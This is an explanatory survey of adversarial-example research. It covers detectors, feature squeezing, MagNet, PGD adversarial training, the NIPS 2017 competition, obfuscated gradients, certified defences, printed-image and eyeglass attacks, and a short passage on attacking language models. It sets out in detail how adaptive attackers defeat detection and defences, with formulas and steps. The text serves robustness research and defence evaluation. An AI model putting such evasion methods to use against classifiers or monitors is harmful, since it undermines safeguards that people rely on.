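This worked on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of it. It failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals, so they looked more typical of the wrong class than the originals did of the right one. To beat the detector on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner made an ordinary adversarial example, then kept altering it, with a penalty for low density, until its density was above that of half the training images. A partly informed attacker who had only 5% of the training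 data did just as well.

Grosse's group also proposed a test based on maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of images differ. The test shuffles the images between the two sets many times and checks whether the original difference is larger than those that arise by chance. It works only on a whole batch of images and can't identify which ones are adversarial. It found no significant difference between natural images and those from the Carlini-Wagner attack, with 100 images on MNIST or 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

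### Random networks and blurred images

Feinman's group had a second idea, based on dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. A network should give a natural image the same label whichever units are off, while an adversarial image may depend on a particular combination. The detector runs the image through the network L times and measures how much the probabilities disagree:

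$$U(x)=\frac1L\sum_{r=1}^{L}\lVert F_r(x)\rVert^2-\Big\lVert\frac1L\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\rVert^2$$

F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities on run r. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is zero. If 29 of 30 runs give one class a probability of 1 and the other run gives a different class a probability of 1, U is about 0.064. This is well above the threshold of 0.02 that Carlini and Wagner used in one test on MNIST. The detector caught 75% of the examples from an attacker unaware of it on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

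Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack put U into the combined model G, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. U is calculated from probabilities, and their wide range upset the balance that the attack needs. Carlini and Wagner then dropped G, sampled several fixed networks with different units switched off, and looked for an image that they all mislabeled in the same way. This succeeded 98% of the time.

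Li and Li's other method replaces every pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 block and then classifies the blurred image. Blurring removed 80% of the unaware attacker's low-confidence examples. But averaging works like another layer of the network, so a fully informed attacker can include it in the gradient calculation.

The table shows how much the detectors increased the average L2 size of the change that a fully informed attacker needed.

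| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on inner layer (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density estimation (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout (Feinman) | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Blurring (Li) | MNIST | 2.05 | no increase |

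Adversarial retraining made the attacker's task only about 10% harder. Carlini and Wagner say dropout required the largest distortion of any defence, at 3.68, although their figure for density estimation is higher. People begin to notice something wrong with the image at a distortion of 3.81. The claim about dropout is better supported on CIFAR-10, where dropout increased the necessary change fivefold and density estimation did not work at all. The changes were still invisible there, but Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken. With dropout, an attacker must fool many random versions of a network. This takes an example about as general as one that transfers between separate networks, and such examples require larger changes.

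### How to test a detector

Carlini and Wagner gave advice to anyone proposing a new defence. They admitted that much of it might seem obvious, but most of the papers they had tested followed none of it. They again called for tests with strong attacks, since most detectors that caught the fast gradient sign method or JSMA failed against stronger ones. Designers should also attack their own detector with full knowledge of how it works, and show that they cannot evade it. Testing on MNIST alone is not enough, since the method that did best there was useless on CIFAR-10.

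They also asked for true and false positive rates instead of a single accuracy figure, because a detector with 60% accuracy might be very useful if it never flags a natural image but useless if its errors are mostly false alarms. They suggested reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%. Hendrycks and Gimpel had summarised their results by the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random natural one, while acknowledging that this measure is not ideal when one kind of image is much rarer than the other.

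Finally, Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to release their source code. The designers of seven of the ten methods had not done so, even after Carlini and Wagner contacted them, so the two had to rebuild those detectors from the papers. Having to rebuild detectors slows independent testing and leaves some doubt about the results, since a rebuilt detector may be weaker than the original.

### Feature squeezing

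Xu and colleagues released feature squeezing in April 2017. They reasoned that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the excess. Their detector classifies an image, simplifies ("squeezes") it, and classifies it again. If the two sets of class probabilities differ too much, it rejects the image. It measures this by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities. The total ranges from 0, when the two sets are identical, to 2, when the classifier gives one class a probability of 1 before squeezing and a different class a probability of 1 after.

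One squeezer reduces the number of brightness levels. On MNIST, it makes every pixel either black or white, with the cutoff at 0.5. If a pixel starts at 0.1 and the attacker raises it to 0.4, it still becomes black. This removes small changes to many pixels. A second squeezer replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The detector uses several squeezers and takes the largest difference. Feature Squeezing sets the threshold using natural images alone, with a target of flagging no more than 5% of them.

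The detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, across up to eleven attacks by attackers unaware of the defence. The false positive rates were 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. When Xu and colleagues set a stricter threshold, lowering the false positive rate to 0.4% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10, detection rates fell to 79% and 62%. The detector did worst against the oldest attack, the fast gradient sign method. It caught only 21% of those examples on CIFAR-10, probably because the method makes larger changes than squeezing can undo.

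In June 2017, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues) reported adversarial examples that survived squeezing for every image tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Reducing the number of brightness levels leaves no useful gradient, so the researchers left that squeezer out of the gradient calculation, started the search from several random points, and kept the images that happened to pass. On CIFAR-10, the model's answers before and after squeezing differed by an average of 0.168 for the adversarial images and 0.225 for the natural ones, so the adversarial images were slightly less suspicious by the detector's measure.

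Xu and colleagues ran this attack on a newer version of their MNIST detector with a much lower threshold. It succeeded on 68% of images, but many of the resulting images were obviously altered. When they cut back every pixel change to at most 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the attack ran without that limit, and an attacker who knew the limit would search within it from the start. They also varied the black-and-white cutoff at random, which reduced the success rate without the limit from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three different cutoffs raised it back to about 47%.

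*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that existing attacks with stronger settings easily got past the combined detector, with little visible change to the images.

### Combining weak detectors

Hendrycks and Gimpel had hoped that a combination of imperfect detectors would be much harder to evade than any single one. Warren He and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by combining Gong's detector, Metzen's detector and Feinman's density detector, and rejecting an image if any of them flagged it. The attacker needed an average distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the undefended network, and the change was still imperceptible. They also tested a combination of one general classifier and many specialists that each knew only some of the classes. It required about 80% more distortion on MNIST but stopped no attacks.

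Combining detectors helps only if they fail on different images. Examples that He et al. made to evade Gong's detector also evaded the density detector 96% of the time and Metzen's 43% of the time. Examples made to evade the density detector evaded the other two only about 20% of the time.

### MagNet

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) avoided training on adversarial examples because a detector trained on one attack may miss others. They instead trained autoencoders to reproduce natural images. An autoencoder trained only on handwritten digits reproduces normal digits well and strange images badly, so MagNet rejects any image with a large reproduction error. It passes the rest through an autoencoder before classifying them, which tends to remove small adversarial changes. On CIFAR-10, it also compares the classifier's outputs before and after this step, much as feature squeezing does.

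MagNet raised accuracy against the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack from zero to 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10, counting rejected images as correct. It lowered accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%. These figures are for an attacker who knew the classifier but not the defence. Meng and Chen reported that MagNet did much worse when the attacker knew its parameters, and they doubted that any defence could withstand such an attacker.

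MagNet relied on the kind of secrecy used in cryptography, where everyone may know the method but not the key. It used eight trained autoencoders and picked one at random for each test. An attack on one autoencoder almost always succeeded if MagNet picked the same one, but more than 90% of images were safe if it picked another. Overall accuracy was about 80%.

But the attacker in this test prepared for only one autoencoder. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders and looked for images that would get past all of them. These images fooled the defender's autoencoders 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack had never used those autoencoders' parameters. The average change to the images grew from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Keeping the parameters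 secret gave little protection because the attacker could train close substitutes. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet was also less effective against a different kind of attack, which keeps the sum of all the pixel changes small, even when the attacker did not know about the defence.

### Detection in 2026

In 2026 researchers were still proposing new detectors, and several tested them against adaptive attacks. *GraphRectify* (2026), which reuses a detector built for one network on another, includes attacks that target the classifier and detector together. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for models that handle images and text. The detector learned from examples of one attack and remained effective against four others. Its designers also tested it against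 an attacker who knew about it.

*USAD* (2026) returns to the idea of comparing sets of images statistically. Its test gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector. With ζ_i the change to image x_i, c_i the correct label, L the classifier's loss and STAT the detector's measure of how far the altered images differ from the natural set D, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\zeta}\ \sum_i L\big(f(x_i+\zeta_i),c_i\big)-\mathrm{STAT}\big(D,\{x_i+\zeta_i\}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\zeta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

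This is the approach that Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017, with one term for fooling the classifier and another for evading the detector.

Some tests are less demanding. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) applied a second classifier to particle physics data and cut the share of successful attacks to between 5% and 8%. The attacks came from other training runs and were not designed to evade the detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which proposes another detector, warns that such results can collapse once an attacker includes the detector's score in the attack. It adds that detecting adversarial examples from a fully informed attacker can be as hard as classifying them correctly, which is the problem detection was meant to avoid.

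## Adversarial training and the public tests of defences in 2017 and 2018

By mid-2017, defensive distillation and nearly all the detectors had failed against attackers who knew about them. Adversarial training, which Goodfellow's group had tried in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method, protected a network against the one-step attack used in training but not against attacks that took several steps. In June 2017, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that training against a stronger attack gave much better results. Over the following year, researchers also tested defences in a public competition, broke most of a new batch of them, and proved limits on the damage any attacker could do to some small networks.

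### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

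Here x is an image, y its correct label and δ the change. S is the set of permitted changes, in this work those that alter no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. Statisticians and engineers had studied problems of this form for decades under the name robust optimisation.

If the worst-case loss in this formula is close to zero, no permitted change can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses. But nobody could compute the inner maximum for a deep network in a reasonable time, because the loss has many separate peaks within the permitted region. Earlier researchers had approximated the maximum with the fast gradient sign method, which treats the loss as linear and takes a single step.

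### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and his co-authors approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the permitted region and then repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
2. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.

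In symbols, with Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Alexey Kurakin and colleagues at Google had already used repeated small steps in 2016, and the random start was the main addition.

An example with a two-pixel image shows why small steps help. Each pixel may change by at most 0.1, and changes of a and b give a loss of 1 + 4a − b + 40ab. At the original image the gradient is (4, −1), so the fast gradient sign method raises the first pixel by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, which increases the loss only from 1 to 1.1. The table shows PGD with steps of 0.04, starting from the original image for simplicity.

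| Step | a | b | Loss | Gradient at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | (4, −1) |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 1.14 | (2.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0 | 1.32 | (4, 2.2) |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.52 | (5.6, 3) |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.64 | (7.2, 3) |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.70 | (8, 3) |

PGD also first lowers the second pixel, but after one step the gradient changes sign and PGD starts raising it. In step 3 the first pixel would have reached 0.12, so the projection moves it back to 0.10. The final loss of 1.70 is the highest possible within the limit.

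In a real network, PGD might still stop at a low peak. The MIT group tested this by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, about as far apart as points picked at random, but the losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The experiments can't rule out a rare, much higher peak that PGD never finds, but the group conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients. They compared this to cryptography, which protects messages only against opponents with limited computing power.

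The group trained networks by attacking each batch of images with PGD and then adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.

### What the training achieved and what it cost

On CIFAR-10, Mądry's group allowed each pixel to change by up to 8/255. They trained the same large network in three ways and measured each version's accuracy on the test images.

| Images used in training | No attack | Fast gradient sign method | PGD, 20 steps |
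|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered by the fast gradient sign method | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The middle row shows how misleading the older kind of adversarial training could be. The network misclassified every image altered by PGD, but it did better on images altered by the fast gradient sign method than on unaltered ones, because that method produces such a narrow range of changes that a network can learn to recognise them.

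The attacks on MNIST could change each pixel by up to 0.3. The PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. A network of the same design with ordinary training classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 6.4% under the fast gradient sign method.

PGD training reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost eight percentage points. It also took roughly eight times as much computation as usual on CIFAR-10 and 41 times as much on MNIST, because the attack added seven and 40 gradient calculations per batch, respectively, to the one needed to adjust the parameters. The networks also had to be large, as very small ones trained against PGD gave every image the same label. Making the CIFAR-10 network ten times wider raised its accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% without an attack,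 but only from 43.7% to 45.8% under PGD.

The MNIST result probably owed something to the simplicity of the images. The group found that only three of the 32 filters in the trained network's first layer did anything. Each of these set pixels below some brightness to zero and passed on the rest. The digit images are almost entirely black and white, so this removes small changes without losing the shape, much as feature squeezing does. Photographs have no such gap between light and dark. But when the group built the filters in by hand and skipped the adversarial training, PGD fooled the network on every test image.

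Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited anyone to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. For MNIST, they trained two networks that differed only in their random starting values, then made one public and kept the other secret.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain, a research group at Google, organised a competition for the 2017 NIPS conference in which attackers and defenders tested each other's work. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) explains that a defence's designers may not think of the attack that breaks it, while an independent team has a strong incentive to look for it.

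The competition had three tracks. Entrants could submit a program that made a classifier give any wrong label, a program that made it give a chosen wrong label, or a classifier meant to resist both. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 photographs that no entrant had seen, and then ran every defence on the results. For each batch of 100 images, they limited the change to any pixel to 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness steps out of 255, and cut back any change that exceeded the limit. Each program had 500 seconds per batch.

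If A is the set of attacks, N the number of images and y_k the correct label of image I_k, then a defence d scored

$$\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big]$$

The bracket is 1 when the label is right and 0 otherwise, so the score is the defence's average accuracy over all the attacks. After the competition, the organisers calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that reduced it most. The table gives both figures for some of the 107 defences.

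| Defence | Place | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise removal (team TSAIL) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding (team iyswim) | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Median filter (team erko) | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Best under its worst attack (Rafael Moraes) | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

A defence can raise its average score by stopping many weak attacks, but a real attacker would use the strongest one available. If the organisers had ranked entries by the last column, the winner would have finished far behind the entry that came 24th.

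The winning team, from Tsinghua University, trained a network to predict the noise an attacker had added to an image, then subtracted the prediction from the image. During training, comparing the outputs of one of a classifier's later layers for the cleaned and original images worked better than comparing the images pixel by pixel. According to the team's paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), they trained on 14 kinds of attack and averaged the outputs of four classifiers, each with its own noise remover.

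The baseline came from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which describes training a network on adversarial examples made for other networks. The second- and fourth-placed teams used networks trained this way, but altered each image before classifying it. The second-placed team enlarged the image by a random amount and put it at a random position in a blank frame. The fourth-placed team used a median filter, one of the methods in feature squeezing.

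The Tsinghua team won both attack tracks too. As they describe in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), they repeated the fast gradient sign method in small steps but gave it a memory of its earlier directions:

$$g^{t+1}=\mu\,g^{t}+\frac{\nabla_x J}{\lVert\nabla_x J\rVert_1}$$

Each step follows the sign of g. With μ = 1, g is the sum of all the gradients so far, each scaled to the same size, so one unusual gradient can't redirect the attack. The team expected the resulting changes to be less closely fitted to one network and so to transfer better to others. They attacked eight networks at once by averaging their logits, and fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the fast gradient sign method. Targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen wrong label, were much harder. The team's succeeded 40.2% of the time, and every targeted attack in the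 competition failed completely against at least one defence.

The attackers could not see the defences or send them test images, so they had to build attacks on other models and rely on those attacks to transfer. Defences that hide gradients or depend on an unknown preprocessing step do well under these rules. Kurakin and colleagues noted that cleaning up the image before classifying it, as the winners did, had already failed against attackers who knew about it. The rules also limited each attack to about five seconds per image. The scores therefore measure only how well the defences resisted attackers who could not study them.

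### Shared attack software

Tests by different groups were hard to compare because each group wrote its own version of the attacks. A network could score well because it was robust or because the attack was badly programmed. CleverHans, a free software library that Goodfellow and Papernot maintained, supplied standard versions. In *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) describe eleven attacks, including PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the winning method from the competition. They revised the report as the library grew, and they ask users to state the version number and all attack settings. If fixing a bug would change published results, the maintainers raised the main version number to warn users not to compare results from before and after the change.

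CleverHans was not the first library of this kind. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) also lists AdversariaLib and ALFASVMLib, two collections of attacks from the University of Cagliari, where Biggio and Roli worked.

The library is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared the horse to networks that get the right answer for the wrong reason. He also told prospective defenders that testing with the library would assure them that their model was robust to the best known attacks. That was too strong, because a standard attack can fail against a weak defence for superficial reasons, as happened with distillation.

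### Nine defences from one conference

By early 2018, many designers were testing their defences against strong attacks with many steps, and several new defences seemed to pass. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted for that spring's ICLR conference. They chose the papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge but offered no mathematical proof. They kept to each paper's limits on the attacker, so a successful attack would disprove the original claim.

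Seven of the nine defences relied on what the three researchers called obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results directly from a defence's design. The researchers distinguished three types and had a way to overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a slightly different value usually gives the same row, so the gradient is zero. Athalye's group ran the defence unchanged to get the network's answer, but replaced the awkward step with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. Many defences first apply some clean-up g that leaves the image looking almost the same, so that g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can then pretend that g does nothing:

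$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx \nabla_x f(x)\,\big|_{\,x=g(x)}$$

The result is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. He and colleagues had treated the brightness squeezer in a similar way in 2017.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. An attack on one set of choices may fail on the next. Attackers can instead average the gradient over many random choices at each step, so that the attack works against the defence's typical behaviour. For one defence that randomly switched off units, ten samples per step were enough.

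The last kind, vanishing or exploding gradients, arises when a defence cleans up an image by passing it through a network many times before classifying it. The whole calculation then acts like one extremely deep network, whose gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large. The attacker can again use an approximation, or search only among images that the clean-up should leave unchanged.

The table gives the accuracy that remained under the new attacks, for each defence used alone.

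| Defence | Images | Kind of obfuscation | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from clean patches | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
| Detection by distance to neighbouring images | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Randomly switching off units | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
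| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, which replaces the image with a generated one | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues counted six defences as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. They found adversarial images among those that Defense-GAN's generator could produce. A perfect version of the defence would have left these images unchanged, but the real version altered them, so the attack failed. A different attack worked only 45% of the time. Imperfections in the implementation may therefore have protected Defense-GAN more than the principle behind it did.

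Both defences that held up were forms of adversarial training. The cascade version held up only in the sense that its designers had accurately reported a modest result, 16% accuracy against changes of up to 0.015 per pixel. Mądry's method kept more than 70% accuracy against changes of that size.

Some of the broken defences had been combined with adversarial training, but the combination did not help. An adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding kept 30% accuracy under attack, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. Its designers had reported 80%, but they had trained it against their own attack, which was too weak.

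They could have noticed the problem because adversarial examples made on another network had reduced the accuracy to 67%. This should not happen if the direct attack is working properly, since an attacker with full knowledge can do everything that one without it can. Athalye's group listed other signs of obfuscated gradients. A one-step attack may beat one with many steps, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, so a failure means that something is wrong with the attack.

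A few of the designers responded. The designers of the image transformations told Athalye's group that their defence might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how it rebuilt the picture. The designers of the detector said they had never meant it as a defence, only as a way to study adversarial examples. Random resizing had come second in the NIPS competition. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, and in the competition report of April 2018 they still wrote that attackers who knew about the defence could not break it completely. Two months earlier, Athalye's attack had reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though an attack counted only if the network was wrong all ten times it was tested.

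*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, was written jointly by attackers, including Carlini and Athalye, and defenders, including Mądry and Papernot. It treats security as only one reason to study adversarial examples. Another is to measure progress that accuracy misses, since a network can outperform people on ordinary images and still do far worse than any person under attack.

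### What the first certificates proved

Even the best attack can only set an upper limit on a network's robustness. Two groups working independently, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, trained networks for which they could prove a lower limit, in the form of a maximum error that no attack within the permitted region can exceed. Such a proof is called a certificate, and it holds against future attacks in that region as well as known ones.

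Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the commonest kind. Such a unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. When the attacker can push the input ẑ anywhere between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, the bend at zero makes the worst case hard to calculate. Wong and Kolter therefore let the output z take any value that satisfies

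$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge\hat z,\qquad z\le\frac{u(\hat z-\ell)}{u-\ell}$$

If ℓ is −1 and u is 3, for instance, a unit with an input of 1 outputs 1, but the looser rule allows any output from 1 to 1.5. The rule covers every effect the attacker can have on the network, and some that are impossible. If the correct class still wins in the worst case under this rule, no permitted change to the image can alter the label. If it loses, the image may or may not be safe. They found a way to compute a safe bound on this worst case with little more than one backward pass through a modified network, and trained the original network to improve the bound.

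Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, started from the gradient. Let f be the wrong class's score minus the correct one's. For any altered image x̃ in the permitted region B around x,

$$f(\tilde x)\le f(x)+\varepsilon\max_{x'\in B}\lVert\nabla f(x')\rVert_1$$

The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient only at the input x, so a defence can defeat it by flattening the loss there. The certificate is based on the largest gradient anywhere in the region, so flattening the loss only at x does not defeat it. That maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so the certificate uses an upper bound on it.

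| Network and images | Largest change per pixel | Error, no attack | Error under PGD | Proven maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter, MNIST | 0.1 | 1.8% | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, MNIST | 0.1 | 4.2% | about 16% | 35% |
| Wong and Kolter, pictures of clothing | 0.1 | 21.7% | 31.6% | 34.5% |
| Wong and Kolter, house numbers | 0.01 | 20.4% | 33.7% | 40.7% |

The networks were tiny by the standards of the time. Raghunathan's had one hidden layer of 500 units and Wong and Kolter's had four layers, which explains much of the difference in their results. On a network like Raghunathan's, Wong and Kolter's method proved a maximum error of 26%. The MNIST limit of 0.1 was also a third of the one Mądry's group used. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network took five hours to train on one graphics processor, between a hundred and a thousand times the usual computation, and they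 said that ImageNet was completely out of reach.

Certification methods also gave weak guarantees for networks that had not been trained for them. Raghunathan's method could prove only that the error of Wong and Kolter's small network was at most 93%, and Wong and Kolter's method could prove only that the error of Raghunathan's network was at most 99%. Late in 2018, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reported a tighter calculation that gave useful guarantees for three networks trained in other ways.

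Wong and Kolter's certificate can also serve as a detector. If the system rejects every image whose label it can't prove to be stable, it will never accept an adversarial example made within the limit from an image it would have classified correctly. It will also reject some harmless images. Certificates of this kind don't cover an attacker who rotates the picture or exceeds the limit.

### More papers on attacks than on defences

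Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that attacks are easier to publish because an attack needs to work only once, while a defence has to withstand every attack its designers allow for. Among the papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security and privacy, Zhang counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The two numbers grew at about the same rate until 2015. Attacks moved ahead around 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021.

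The gap between attack and defence papers appears to narrow after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the delay before new papers appear in overviews. The choice of overviews also affects the totals. One on black-box attacks cites 34 times as many attack papers as defence papers, while those on subjects such as certified robustness cite more defences. The ratio also varies by venue. Security conferences had 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper and AI venues had 1.12, while ICLR had slightly more defence papers than attack papers. The failures at ICLR in 2018 therefore happened at a conference relatively open to defences, and more defence papers would not by themselves have produced defences that worked.

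### Small changes and language models in 2025 and 2026

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini, argue that a decade of research had not solved even the "toy" problem of robustness to small, bounded changes. Their paper first appeared as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and a 2026 conference published it as *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

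Rando and colleagues think that large language models make matters worse, because the parts of Mądry's formula no longer have clear meanings. For an image classifier, S is a limit on pixel changes and L measures how wrong the label is. For a chatbot, an attacker may type anything, and there is no exact measure of a harmful answer. Text also comes in separate words and symbols, so an attacker can't follow a gradient in small steps. They report that people still found better attacks on language models than automatic methods did, which leaves defenders without an equivalent of PGD to train against.

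They also set out the opposing view, that the field has simply moved from an artificial problem to the real one. They respond that showing a deployed system can be made to do harm is useful even without precise definitions. But they treat scientific progress as a separate aim, and expect it to come from narrow problems with fixed rules, as it did with limits on pixel changes.

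## Stop signs, eyeglasses and the dispute over real-world danger

L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner attack all set exact pixel values in an image file that goes straight to the network. An attacker who wants to fool a car or a security camera can't do this, because the camera takes its own picture, at varying distances, angles and light levels. A change of a few brightness steps might be lost in that picture. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups tested whether attacks could still work through a camera, then argued over whether the answer mattered outside a laboratory.

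### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, made adversarial versions of ImageNet pictures for Inception v3, an image classifier whose parameters they knew. They printed the pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped photographs to the classifier. They did nothing to help the adversarial changes survive printing and photographing, but they kept the conditions easy, with indoor light and the camera pointing roughly straight at the page.

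"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared the fast gradient sign method with two attacks that take many small steps. One raises the network's loss, and the other pushes the picture towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the network's accuracy on about 100 random pictures per attack, with no pixel changed by more than 16 brightness steps out of 255. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that no longer worked after the pictures were printed and photographed.

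| Attack | Unaltered, photographed | Altered, original file | Altered, photographed | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Small steps | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Small steps, least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The attack that most often fooled the network with the original files was the least successful once the pictures were printed and photographed. Kurakin and his co-authors suggest that attacks with many steps find subtler changes, which a printer and a camera easily destroy. Photographing undid even more of the least-likely-class attack's successes, 87.5%, when the test used only pictures that the network got wrong with at least 80% confidence. Very small changes also had little effect. When the fast gradient sign method could change each pixel by at most two brightness levels, the network correctly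 labelled 54.5% of the photographed pictures, compared with 65.7% of unaltered ones. In separate tests on a computer, changing the brightness or contrast undid few attacks, while blur, noise and image compression could undo 80% to 90% of those made in small steps.

The only complete program in the study was an open-source demonstration app for phones. It mislabelled some printed pictures that the researchers had made without using the app's model.

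*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a later version of the experiment, in which printing destroyed the changes made by both the fast gradient sign method and PGD. The attacks could overcome this by taking account of how the network classified the photographed printouts, which often reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

### Eyeglasses and face recognition

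Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, planned for real-world conditions from the start. They could fool a face-recognition network on a computer by changing each pixel of a face by an average of 1.7 brightness steps, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9. They therefore left the face unchanged and put much larger changes on eyeglass frames, which covered about 6% of the picture. They looked for a single pattern that worked across a set of photographs of the wearer, and favoured smooth patches of colour that a printer could reproduce. Printing a pair of frames cost about 22 cents.

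Three of the researchers wore the frames. They attacked two networks they had trained themselves, one to recognise ten people and the other 143, and knew all the parameters of both. The wearer tried either to avoid recognition ("dodging") or to pass for a particular person picked at random. Real systems often reject matches below a set confidence, so the team also counted the impersonations that cleared such a threshold.

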